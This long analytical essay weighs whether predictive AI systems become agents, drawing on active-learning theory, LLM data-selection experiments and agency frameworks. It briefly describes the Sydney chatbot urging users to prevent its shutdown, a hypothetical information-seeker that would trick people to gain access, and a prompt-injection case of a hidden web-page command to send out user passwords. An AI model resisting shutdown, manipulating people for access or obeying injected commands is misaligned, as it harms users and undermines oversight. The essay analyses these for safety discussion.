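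Opening a door at random gives the correct value of T with probability 9/16, because the door is right one time in eight and its digit matches T by luck half of the remaining times. This gives 0.011 bits of information about T. The map alone gives none, so greedy selection opens a door first. Reading the map would then give 0.114 bits, because it might show that the opened door was the right one, while opening a second door would give about 0.011. Greedy selection therefore reads the map. Seven times in eight, the map shows that the right door is one the system hasn't opened, and the system has no looks left to open it. On average, it learns a total of 0.125 bits about T. A system with lookahead reads the map first, opens the right door and learns the full bit.

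One more look would have corrected that mistake, but Golovin and colleagues construct a family of problems in which greedy selection never recovers. For example, a machine might have 1,024 components, one of which is faulty. An engineer can test the components one at a time. A panel of ten lights also displays the faulty component's number in binary, but it has an even chance of being wired backwards, in which case every light shows the opposite of what it should. A separate check reveals whether the panel is wired backwards.

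The wiring check gives no information about which component is faulty, and neither does any single light while the wiring is unknown. Testing one component gives about 0.011 bits, so greedy selection tests one component after another and needs about 512 tests on average. An engineer who checks the wiring first and then reads the ten lights needs 11. For *n* hypotheses, the ratio between these two numbers of tests grows in proportion to *n*/log *n* in this family of problems.

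Neither example requires planning more than two tests ahead, because the wiring check followed by one light halves the number of suspects.

Changing what the system is meant to learn can also help. The greedy rule in the door example counted only information about T. If the unknown includes the position of the right door, the map provides three bits, and greedy selection reads it first. But a system designed to learn everything wastes effort on things that make no difference. Suppose a patient's illness has 100 equally likely causes, each with its own test, and only one of those causes would change the treatment. The doctor needs only the test for that cause. A rule designed to identify the cause ranks all 100 tests equally and may run about 50 of them.

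Golovin and colleagues solve both problems with a better score. They list all pairs of hypotheses that lead to different conclusions and count how many of those pairs a test is expected to eliminate. In the machine example, a hypothesis is a faulty component together with a state of the wiring. The wiring check eliminates three quarters of the pairs, while testing one component eliminates about 0.3% of them on average. A greedy rule with this score finishes in 11 tests, as many as the engineer who planned. The score also satisfies the diminishing-returns condition in general, which limits the average number of tests to 2 ln(1/*p*) + 1 times the best possible. That bound is loose, at about 16 times for this machine, but it rules out the kind of failure that occurs with information gain.

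They also tried a faster version of the rule on an experiment in which people chose between gambles, to find out which economic theory best described each person. The faster version usually beat information gain and the other common scores. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends the approach to tests whose errors are related, again with a greedy rule and a bound on how much more testing it can need than the best policy.

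So the failure of one greedy rule does not show that a system has to plan, and planning does not always solve the problem. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of observations jointly encode the location of a prize in a complicated way. They show that without diminishing returns, any fast algorithm can fall short of the best policy by a factor almost as large as the number of available picks. An agent trained on such problems would face the same limit, unless the problems it encountered had some regularity it could learn.

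### Policies trained to choose experiments

A trained policy can do much of the planning beforehand. Deep Adaptive Design, a system by Foster and colleagues, is a neural network that takes the record of an experiment and returns the next step. It learns entirely in simulation. The training program draws a possible truth, θ₀, from the range its designers consider plausible. The network then picks an experiment, the program simulates the result, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

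The program then scores the whole series. It draws *L* other possible truths and compares how well each explains the record *h* of simulated experiments and results:

score = log₂ [ *p*(*h* | θ₀) / average *p*(*h* | θ) ],

where the average covers θ₀ and the *L* alternatives. If the results fit every candidate equally well, the score is zero. If they rule out all the alternatives, it reaches its maximum of log₂(*L* + 1), which is 10 bits for 1,023 alternatives. On average the score never exceeds the true information gain, and it approaches it as *L* grows. The program adjusts the network in the direction that raises the score and starts again with a new θ₀. Because the score covers the whole series, a network trained this way gets credit for reading a map that only pays off later.

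Foster and colleagues write that the system outperformed alternative strategies on several problems like those in epidemiology, physics and psychology. They emphasize its speed most. Between experiments, the conventional greedy method has to update its probability estimates and search for the next experiment, and both calculations are slow. The trained network chooses the next experiment in milliseconds. Their example is a political survey in which each answer determines the next question, and respondents won't sit through long delays. If the network gets better results than the conventional method, that may be partly because it looks ahead and partly because it avoids the approximations the conventional method has to make at every step.

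This training method needs a simulator through which the program can calculate gradients. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* that later researchers removed this requirement by using reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues use it in their own system, IMBUE. After each round, a second part of IMBUE's network estimates the unknown, and the reward is the increase in the log-probability that this estimate gives to the true value. The rewards add up to the total increase over all rounds.

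Their training formula, however, credits each choice only with the reward from its own round. It does not directly reward a policy for reading a map whose benefit comes one round later. Reinforcement learning can therefore still produce a greedy policy, and an ordinary search program can look far ahead without any training. Branwen's argument tends to treat learning to choose and planning ahead as a single ability.

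The slower, conventional rule can start from new beliefs whenever an expert supplies them, but most trained policies have no input for such information and are tuned to the range of truths on which they trained. Zhao and colleagues added two inputs, one for an expert's beliefs about each unknown and one for results from earlier runs of the experiment. They found that supplying even good information this way could make a policy perform worse, because the policy had not learned when to rely on it. This is a small practical example of the condition on Branwen's short proof, that an added option can hurt a trained system until it learns when to ignore it.

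Their remedy is a filter that compares outside information with the results so far and discards whatever appears inconsistent. They trained it on earlier runs, of which 70% were relevant and 30% were not. On four standard test problems, the full system learned faster in the early rounds when the outside information was reliable. When the information was unreliable, the system did nearly as well as a policy that didn't use it.

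People also have to give all these systems a model of how results depend on the unknown quantity. Training is possible because someone can write a simulator that produces realistic results for any true value of that quantity and any experiment. This works for a survey or a physical measurement with well-understood errors, but it helps little when a scientist doesn't yet know which quantities matter. The second half of Branwen's step therefore holds only when the system has somewhere to practise and either experiments depend on one another or decisions have to be quick. In other cases, a greedy rule with a suitable score may do nearly as well.

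### What an agent needs besides choices

Whether any of these systems is an agent depends on more than how it picks data. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent and still have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

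Applying the definition of goal-directedness takes some care. In their examples, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier rewarded in training only for accurate probabilities has no goal, but one whose training counts mistakes about a particular class twice does have a preference.

Expected information gain is an unusual objective on this test because it favours getting an answer without favouring any particular answer. Swapping the labels "faulty" and "working" in the machine example would leave every score the same, and in that respect a system that seeks information resembles the accurate classifier. But another experiment can never have a negative expected information gain. If there is no penalty for running experiments, a system that maximises the total will therefore always do at least as well with more of them, and with more kinds to choose from.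 The objective of a classifier that takes its data as given does not reward running more experiments.

Choosing data therefore introduces a narrow kind of preference, for access to data. Its effects depend on the other two pillars, as five cases show.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from a fixed pool | Marks existing items for a person to label | Favours informative items, whatever their labels | Estimates its own uncertainty |
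| Greedy experiment choice | Requests or runs experiments from a list | Favours the largest gain in the next round | Predicts the possible results of each experiment |
| Lookahead | Uses the same list | Favours the largest total gain, and takes useless-looking steps to reach it | Also predicts its own later beliefs and choices |
| Learned policy | Uses the same list | Follows whatever its training rewarded | Carries planning or habits in its network, reliable near its training problems |
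| Acquires access or resources | Can add to the list | Values money, accounts or equipment for the data they bring | Understands the people and systems that control access |

A program that picks from a fixed pool can influence only the order in which people label things that already exist. Most people would call it a tool, as Karnofsky did with a program that recommends what data to collect. A program that chooses experiments greedily is not much different as long as a person carries them out. If the program runs them directly through machines, it uses up materials and may change what it is studying. Golovin and Krause exclude such changes from their theory, which assumes that observing one thing changes nothing else. That assumption roughly holds for a blood test but not for a trial dose of a drug.

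Some selection rules favor particular results more strongly than information gain does. A program that looks for the hottest room in a building scores high readings above low ones, so it is goal-directed by this definition even if it only ever plans which thermometer to read next. How far ahead a system plans does not determine whether it favors some results over others.

With lookahead, a system takes a step that has no value in itself in order to reach something else later, which resembles the behaviour safety researchers worry about. But the system can report its plan and leave the action to a person. A person can approve and carry out a short plan such as "Read the map, then open the door it names", so Karnofsky's separation between calculating an action and executing it still holds. The separation gets harder to maintain as plans grow. A complete plan for ten tests with two possible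 results each can contain 1,023 decisions, so a reviewer must either approve the whole plan at once or return after every result.

A learned policy is even harder to review. The conventional method produces a list of experiments with a score for each, so a person can see why one ranked first, but a network may return only the next experiment. Bengio and colleagues point out that planning can be implicit in such a network, as when a chess program proposes a strong move without searching. In the survey example, having a person approve each question would bring back the delay that the network was built to remove. But the designers still write the list of possible questions, and the network can only select from that list.

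The last case removes that limit. Suppose the map in the door example is in a locked office. A program with enough looks and the ability to plan will assign value to the key, because the key leads to the map and the map leads to T. If the program can also send messages or spend money, the same calculation will assign value to persuading the caretaker or hiring a locksmith. The information-gain formula does not distinguish an honest request from a trick. This program can use the same planning algorithm as the one that read the map off a table, with only the list of available actions changed.

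This locates the step from tool to agent more precisely than Branwen does. A system can choose data very well, using lookahead and a trained policy, while taking only actions that its designers listed in advance. It becomes the kind of agent that Karnofsky's critics feared when it can extend that list itself. People might give it that power to get better data, but they can make that decision separately from choosing how it selects data. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar separation when they claim that a system without goals of its own could still design good experiments.

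### Are predictions already actions?

Branwen would object that this makes distinctions where none exist. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he notes that researchers can treat any output as an action, including a classifier's label for a picture, and reward the system for what follows. AlphaGo began as a network that predicted the next move in records of human games. In that form it was a tool trained the same way as an image classifier. But its output was also a move, so a person could have played against it by placing the suggested stones on a board.

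He is right that the form of a system's output doesn't determine whether it is an agent. But two systems with the same form of output can differ in whether the consequences of their moves affect their training. If a new rule made the player with less territory win, a network trained to predict the moves in old games would go on suggesting the same moves, because the records would not change. A network trained by playing to win would learn different moves, because its training depends on which moves lead to a win.

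According to Branwen's essay, YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. Both systems produce a list of videos, but the newer one also takes into account what users do after following its suggestions. The work's lead author said in 2019 that it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar material, and called it the largest improvement from any single launch at YouTube in two years. This is good evidence that acting on users can be valuable to a company, but it doesn't show that the system became better at predicting. Branwen himself attributes the benefit to accounting for later effects.

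His boldest example of this is Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his standard example of a tool. Branwen suggests it is a "secret agent". He argues that Google wants traffic and advertising revenue, and is "doubtless" running experiments that show different versions to different users to see which gets used more. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic on the roads, and their phones send the new conditions back to Google. Seen from outside, the service has a reward, a large set of actions and constant feedback from the world. Karnofsky had already replied to this point in his 2012 essay, where he argued that one can fit a goal to any pattern of behaviour, but that no single quantity drives the program's operation.

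Part of Branwen's case concerns influence, which is different from having a goal. A route finder can slow traffic without having any preference about congestion. If every driver gets the route that is fastest for that driver alone, all of them may arrive later than they would have with some coordination, as in Braess's paradox. An election forecast can likewise change how people vote even if the forecaster cares only about accuracy.

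The stronger part of Branwen's example is about selection among versions. The calculation Karnofsky described would give the same answer if Google's advertising rates doubled tomorrow. Over several years the answer might change, if Google kept whichever versions increased use. But as long as employees decide which versions to keep, the company is the one pursuing revenue, and the program is a tool it uses. If software made those decisions automatically, the whole loop would have all three pillars to some degree, even if the route finder inside it stayed just as simple. Branwen infers the experiments from how Google generally works and does not document them, so his example illustrates how a tool could become part of an agent but is weaker evidence that this one has.

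The example also shows that data selection itself could easily affect people. A navigation service can measure how fast a back road is only when someone drives along it. If the service sent a few drivers that way to find out, it would be running an experiment on them, even if it chose the road with a simple greedy rule and still only displayed a route on a map.

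## Did language models get their abilities from data they chose?

Branwen argues in step 3 that the best predictors will be agents. Large language models are the obvious test of this. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. No earlier predictor could handle so wide a range of subjects. If step 3 explains how they got that good, they should have helped choose the text.

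### Who picks the text

Most pretraining text comes from copies of the public web. People decide which copies to use, then write rules to remove duplicates and junk. FineWeb, a widely used public data set, was made this way from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

Small models do some of the later sorting. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier scored at least 3 for educational quality, on a scale from 0 to 5. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) used a multilingual version of this classifier on 2.4 billion web documents in six languages, and only 1.56% of them scored 3 or higher. Other methods favour documents whose word sequences resemble those in a collection that people consider good. Others train a small trial model to work out how much of the corpus should come from each type of source.

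According to *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026), the dominant methods of selecting data for large language models fix the corpus before training begins. The model being trained therefore has no influence on which data these methods select. Companies publish little about the data used to train their largest models, so this description relies mostly on public data sets and research.

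Earlier models help to select or write some of the data that later models are trained on. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to reproduce an existing language model's quality ratings, and some developers use models to rephrase web text before training on it. This is the closest ordinary practice comes to what Branwen describes, but people chose educational quality as the criterion and set the threshold. The scores also don't depend on what the new model has already learned, which is the main basis for choosing data in active learning.

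Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised until June 2026) describes current practice similarly, listing "the status quo of passive offline data collection" among the reasons chatbots disappoint knowledge workers. Branwen still expects active learning to do much better, but by his account, language models reached their 2026 abilities mainly through passive learning.

### Barak's forklift

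In May 2023, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak offered an explanation for this in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, comparing intelligence to physical strength. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to measure the strength of the person and the machine together. Barak suggested that a language model is a forklift for intelligence. It continues text, and people can phrase many problems as text to continue. As the model improves at this, it can solve more problems without having goals of its own, because its user supplies them. The user may be a person or an AI agent, and developers can make such an agent from the same model with further training or a suitable prompt.

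In reply to a question about Branwen's essay, Barak said he expected people to build agents and find them useful. He disagreed about where the intelligence would come from, because he thought prediction on static data was hard to beat as a way to turn computation into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, went into next-token prediction. He added that a model cannot take trillions of learning steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

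Fan and Jaggi's experiments show how quickly text can provide feedback. Their small language model, with 124 million parameters, processed 131,072 tokens in a tenth of a second during training on four processors. Each token tests a prediction against a known answer, so the model received about 1.3 million corrections per second. It trained on 33.6 billion tokens. A system that got one correction per second from the outside world would need more than 1,000 years to collect as many. Games and simulators can provide feedback much faster than that, which is how AlphaGo learned from playing itself, but nobody has a fast simulator for most of the subjects people write about.

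Barak's percentage measures how computation was divided among the stages of training, and a short final stage could change a model's abilities by more than its share of computation suggests. The percentage is also for a 2022 model, and developers have since devoted a larger share of computation to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Branwen still partly agrees with Barak, writing in *Guardian Angels* that reinforcement learning in language models mostly brings out abilities they already had.

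Barak's argument would still fail if a model could learn far more from the same amount of computation by choosing the text it trains on. Whether a model can do this depends on how much computation the choosing takes.

### The price of choosing

Text already contains its labels, so a model that chooses its own training text can save only the computation it would have spent on less useful text. Choosing the text also takes computation.

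A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to predict one token, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4N more, so training on a token takes about 6N operations.

Suppose the model scores ten tokens for every one it trains on. To score a token, the model predicts it and measures the error, which takes 2N operations. The model then uses 20N operations for scoring and 6N for training, or 26N for each token it trains on. The same computation would train it on 4.3 random tokens, so selection saves computation only if the model learns more from each chosen token than from 4.3 random ones. If a separate model a tenth the size does the scoring, the total falls to 8N and the threshold to 1.3 random tokens.

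Some methods use a score that takes more compute. They run the full training calculation on each candidate to find how it would change the parameters, then compare that change with the one that would most improve the model on a set of target examples. This takes 6N of compute per candidate, although the program can reuse the calculation for the text it keeps.

The middle three columns of this table show how many random tokens a chosen token must be worth before selection saves computation. The last column shows how many standard deviations the kept text scores above the average candidate, if scores follow a normal distribution.

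| Text kept | Full model scores | Model a tenth the size scores | Full training calculation | Advantage of kept text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 | 1.07 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 64 | 22 | 3.1 | 64 | 2.51 |

When selection runs the full training calculation on every candidate, a chosen token has to be worth as much as all the candidates in its group together to justify the computation. If the value of different texts simply adds up, this is possible only when the rejected text would do more harm than good. Otherwise the model would learn more from training on all the candidates with the same amount of computation.

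The values in the last column grow slowly. Fan and colleagues prove that, assuming a normal distribution, the expected extra improvement from selecting text for one training step is approximately that column's number times the standard deviation of the scores. Going from 2 candidates to 64 takes 32 times as much scoring but only about triples the advantage. The advantage per candidate scored is greatest with two candidates, at 0.40 standard deviations, and falls to 0.18 with ten. Fan and colleagues also derive a best ratio of two.

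Branwen's 2016 essay mentions a similar result about queues. Someone who joins the shorter of two queues avoids most of the long waits that come from picking one at random, and choosing among three or more helps only a little more. This supports his view that some choice is valuable, and suggests that a selector can get much of the benefit from very simple choices.

The theorem also implies that if all the candidates would help about equally, selection gains almost nothing however many the program considers, because their scores have almost no spread. Fan and colleagues show that the spread can depend on the training method as well as the text. Some methods combine each proposed correction to a parameter with a running average of past corrections, then use only the sign of the result. The average usually outweighs the correction from any one document, so different documents lead to nearly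 the same update and get nearly the same score.

### Testing selection during training

Researchers have tried many ways to use a model's current state to influence what it trains on next. In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues introduced RHO-LOSS, which aims to pick points that are, as their title puts it, "learnable, worth learning, and not yet learnt". For example, it aims to skip a page of random characters, which has a high error but is not learnable, and a common phrase that the model has already learnt. According to Fan and Jaggi, Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that the gains from selecting data during training largely disappeared for language models once they counted the computation needed to score the data.

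A newer method seemed to reverse that finding. In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate how each candidate would change the model's parameters and favour the candidates whose changes would help most on a target set. They compress the calculations to save time and pick partly at random to keep the text varied. In a test with a model the size of GPT-2 XL, they report an average gain of 2.2 percentage points over random selection on ten benchmarks and an eightfold saving in computation. They estimate that selection itself adds 4.7% to the computation.

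When Fan and Jaggi ran OPUS on their 124-million-parameter model, each training step took 7.3 times as long as a step with randomly selected text, or 4.4 times as long in a faster version of OPUS. Random selection completed its 256,000 steps in 28.8 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). In about the same processor time, OPUS completed only about 39,000 steps. Its loss on the benchmark questions, which measures how badly the model predicts them, was 3.63, compared with 3.52 for random selection. MATES, a 2024 method that trains a separate model to predict which documents will help, reached 3.57.

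A total overhead of 4.7% is hard to reconcile with the sum above, even allowing that Fan and Jaggi used a smaller model than Wang and colleagues did and may have implemented OPUS, a competitor to their own method, less efficiently. Their version of OPUS scores only the first 512 tokens of each candidate, a quarter of a full 2,048-token sequence. With two full-length candidates for each one kept, running the full training calculation on a quarter of each would still add about 50% to the training compute. The lower figure must rely on further shortcuts or leave out some of the scoring.

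DAiSy, a system proposed by Fan and Jaggi, does most of the scoring outside the language model. Before training, another model converts each document into 768 numbers that summarize its content. During training, DAiSy regularly estimates how much each document in the current batch helps the language model on the target examples. This takes little extra computation because the model is already training on those documents. DAiSy then fits a simple formula with 769 weights that predicts a document's usefulness from its 768 numbers. It uses the formula to rank the next group of candidates, and the language model trains on the highest-ranked ones.

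With four candidates for each one kept, these steps add about 5.6% to the computation. The small model's runs took between 13% and 51% longer than runs with random selection, depending on the number of candidates. These figures do not seem to include the computation needed to convert the documents into numbers beforehand. For a single small model, that could easily outweigh the saving, but a developer who trains many models on the same corpus can spread that computation over all of them.

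This table gives Fan and Jaggi's results for the 124-million-parameter model. Every version trained on the same amount of text. In the rows that mention DAiSy, there were 64 candidates for each one kept. Higher benchmark accuracy and lower loss are better.

| How the text was chosen | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | Loss on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| At random from FineWeb | 43.2% | 2.89 |
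| FineWeb-Edu, a fixed filter | 45.1% | 3.09 |
| DAiSy, aiming at sixteen web topics equally | 43.1% | 2.92 |
| DAiSy, aiming at high-quality educational pages | 46.5% | 3.17 |
| DAiSy, aiming at benchmark questions | 48.5% | 3.28 |

With benchmark questions as the target, DAiSy reached random selection's final loss on the benchmark questions with 7.6 times fewer tokens, even with only four candidates for each one kept. A larger model, with 720 million parameters, needed 4.7 times fewer. The target questions came from the training sections of five of the eight benchmarks, so the model was trained on text chosen to resemble part of its test, although not on the test questions themselves. Accuracy also rose when the target was educational pages that contained no benchmark questions.

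When the target was benchmark questions, selection improved benchmark results but raised the loss on general web text by 0.39, which means the model gave the actual next token about a third less probability on average. When the target covered sixteen web topics equally, selection improved neither measure. Selection mainly shifted the model's abilities toward the target, which people had chosen. These experiments give little evidence that a model can learn everything faster by choosing its training data.

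The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is most relevant to step 3, because that filter selected all its text before training. It achieved 58% of the accuracy gain that DAiSy got by targeting similar educational pages, and 78% for the 720-million-parameter model. Fan and Jaggi ran each version only once, so part of the remaining difference could be chance. On these results, choosing good text helps a good deal, but most of the benefit doesn't require involving the model being trained.

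This also slightly weakens Barak's position. He treats intelligence as something that grows with computation and the amount of data, but these models differed in ability after training on equal amounts of text. The content of the text also mattered, even though the models didn't have to choose it.

DAiSy is not much of an agent either. It compares documents from an existing corpus and takes the highest-scoring ones, without considering how one choice will affect later ones. Its selection formula has 769 weights, nearly a million times fewer than the larger language model it selects data for. Branwen expected the abilities that make a system a good agent to make it good at choosing data, but DAiSy chose data using a greedy rule with almost no intelligence of its own.

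Selection can also hurt a model's performance. In another experiment, Fan and Jaggi used text in six languages, about half of it Chinese, with a target that gave the languages equal weight. When DAiSy kept one of every sixteen candidates, about 80% of training was on Chinese text, and the model got worse at the other five languages. A target made from high-quality web pages led to a more even mixture.

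Some researchers expect selection to matter more as text becomes scarce. Wang and colleagues cite projections that high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2028, and argue that each training step should therefore use the best text available. But selection works by rejecting text, which makes most sense when a developer has more text than compute to train on it. Fan and Jaggi tested selection with scarce text by limiting the corpus to 10 billion tokens and training for 33.6 billion, so that even random selection used each document more than three times. The benefit of selection shrank considerably, and some versions of DAiSy returned to the same documents so often that the model began to memorise them. DAiSy did better when its formula gave less weight to old results, which made it quicker to drop documents the model had already learned.

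If text runs out, developers will need a way to get new text more than a way to choose among old documents. Getting new text is closer to the active learning Branwen had in mind, in which a system requests data it doesn't already have.

### When answers are expensive

Choosing examples is much easier to justify if a person has to supply the answer for each training example. Suppose that an answer costs as much as 1,000N operations. A random example then costs as much as 1,006N operations, and an example chosen from ten candidates costs as much as 1,026N. The chosen example needs to be only 1.02 times as useful as a random one, compared with 4.3 times when the answers are free. For a model with a billion parameters, one of Fan and Jaggi's processors performs 1,000N operations in about four thousandths of a second, so almost any human answer costs far more than that computing time.

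Active learning theory was designed for cases where labels are expensive, such as when a company needs lawyers to classify contracts or doctors to label scans. The computation needed to score examples matters little next to the experts' fees, and choosing which examples to label can bring large gains. Those gains don't explain how language models got their general abilities, because pretraining text already contains the words the model learns to predict, so nobody has to label it.

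The system Branwen proposes in *Guardian Angels* also depends on answers that are hard to get. He wants a language model that imitates a single user's values and preferences and keeps learning from that user's corrections. Existing documents may contain little about how the user would judge an unusual case, because people spend most of their time on ordinary things. The model would therefore generate questions for the user, whose time would limit how many could be answered.

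He already uses a simple version of this. He gives a language model an essay or interview and has it think of many questions for the author. The model writes several possible answers to each question, then asks the question it judges most interesting. He finds that it tends to choose questions whose answers are hard to predict. This resembles choosing by expected information gain, since you learn little from asking a question if every plausible answer is the same. But the model uses its own judgement instead of an exact calculation, and it may mistake a question that is merely hard to answer for one that would reveal something useful.

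Branwen suggests that a model could learn more about him from his answers to a dozen such questions than from millions of additional tokens of his ordinary writing. He gives examples but does not measure the effect. He also says that choosing questions can make errors fall exponentially. But people's preferences are not fully consistent, so the limit for unreliable labels applies. If the best model of the person gets one answer in ten wrong, choosing questions can reduce the number of answers needed by at most a factor of ten. That would still be valuable when every answer takes up the user's time.

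### Attention and other internal actions

Some of the actions in Branwen's essay became standard in language models. The clearest success is attention, which weights the relevant words in his translation example. By 2018, he had noted a trend toward networks built mainly or entirely from attention. Transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models, depend on attention.

When a transformer processes a token, it compares that token with each earlier one and calculates a relevance score *s* for each pair. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

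weight of token *j* = e^(*s*_*j*) / Σ_*i* e^(*s*_*i*)

If three earlier tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then combines information from all three in those proportions. It does this many times in parallel and over many layers, with different scores each time.

Attention is an action only in a very broad sense, because the network reads all the available tokens and gives some of them small weights instead of choosing one and leaving the others unread. A slight change in a token's score causes a slight change in the prediction, so ordinary training can calculate directly how to adjust the scores. Branwen points out that all-or-nothing choices, such as which item to read from a memory, may require reinforcement learning because they don't allow this calculation. Attention became widely used partly because it avoids that difficulty.

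In Bengio and colleagues' terms for agency, attention adds to a system's intelligence but gives it no new affordances, because it changes only how the network processes text it already has. Attention also gives the system no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another. Its success supports Branwen's claim that flexible internal processing improves prediction, but is only weak evidence that good predictors will become agents in any sense that matters for safety.

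The same is true of mixture-of-experts networks, which Branwen also mentioned and many large language models now use. These networks send each token through only a few of their parts to save computation. His prediction that networks would spend more computation on harder problems also came true in a new form, with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train those models with reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence for his argument than attention is.

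Other items on his list have made less progress in ordinary training. He expected learned programs to choose things such as the learning rate and the design of the network. His essay quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who predicted in 2019 that automated search would entirely replace existing design and training tricks in less than ten years. That deadline has not passed, but Fan and Jaggi's 2026 models still use a published network design and a learning rate that follows a preset schedule. One exception is Lion, a training method that researchers at Google found with an automated search and one of the five that Fan and colleagues compare. Experiments at universities may not reflect what the largest companies do, but they suggest that automated design is not yet the default.

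Attention raises a different safety problem. A chatbot's instructions and the documents it reads are text in the same context, and Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* that models cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. A web page might contain a hidden command to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the model can only display text, the user may notice something strange in its answer, but a model that controls an email account could send the passwords before anyone notices.

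## What made language models into agents?

In April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone could now say who had been right about tools and agents (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben_West, 2023). JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong. AI was much more generally intelligent than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but it was also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected a system to need agency to become so capable. He added that a model able to pass a law school admission test should have been better at taking actions. ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, had needed to coax GPT-4 through fairly simple sequences of actions.

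Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about where AI was heading. Unless people agreed to slow the development of agents, he would count himself very wrong if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years, unable to take long series of actions on their own or keep learning while in use.

Most of Kokotajlo's test was settled well before 2028. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, now measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The longest horizon therefore grew more than 250-fold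 in about three years. Kokotajlo's condition about learning while in use is harder to judge, because developers still do most of a model's training before they release it.

Language models did become agents, but Branwen's step 3 is only one possible explanation. It implies that they became agents because systems that choose their own data learn best. They could also have picked up agent-like behaviour by imitating people in their training text, or developers could have trained them to finish tasks because customers pay for that. All of these may have contributed, but only the first would support the claim that agents are more intelligent.

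### Agents in the training text

Text records what people do as well as what they know. It includes chess games with commentary, repair manuals, and logs in which a programmer runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. To predict the next line of such a log, a model has to predict the programmer's next action. A short program can then run the predicted command, add the result to the text and ask the model to continue. Tallinn had described this loop to Karnofsky in 2011. One commenter in the Ben_West thread noted that people on the internet had already shown they would quickly build such things themselves, whatever the laboratories did.

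Another commenter, Habryka, objected to Addison's "non-agentic", arguing that the models predict humans, and humans are "pretty agentic". He mentioned Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which had tried to persuade many of its users to prevent its shutdown. Sydney's behaviour looks like pursuing a goal but could come from continuing a familiar kind of story. The difference may not matter much to the person it is talking to once the system can act on what it writes.

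Although a model that learns to act this way has had no part in choosing its data, it benefits from how the people who wrote the text chose theirs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen compares a Go data set of human games with one made by generating boards at random and judging each move by letting random players finish the game. He expects the random data to work much worse, because human players have already narrowed an enormous number of possible positions to the few that come up in good play.

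The text used to train language models includes much of what people learned by running experiments, fixing machines, and losing lawsuits. A model trained passively on this text therefore benefits from centuries of active learning by others. This supports Branwen's view that data from agents is better than data collected at random, but not his conclusion that the learner itself must be an agent.

Imitation has a weakness on long tasks, though. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair a mistake will finish a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9%, it will finish a 693-step task about half the time. A tenfold cut in mistakes therefore makes the time horizon about ten times as long, even if the model has learned no new facts. Noticing and undoing mistakes would lengthen it further, but finished work contains few examples of recovery, just as recordings of a good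 driver contain few examples of getting back into lane. A model can collect such examples by attempting tasks itself.

### Rewards for finished work

Reinforcement learning gives a model this practice. In the version most relevant here, the model attempts a problem and a program sets the reward by checking the result. Coding suits this method because a computer can run and test the finished code, and companies will pay for working software. Mathematics suits it because many problems have a single correct answer.

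Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, described such a system in unusual detail and released their code and data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from nearly zero to 50%. To make answers easy to check, they had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the new version, the solver has to write the answer as *k* − *m*√*n* and report *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19.

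The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the training program compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model than a common one.

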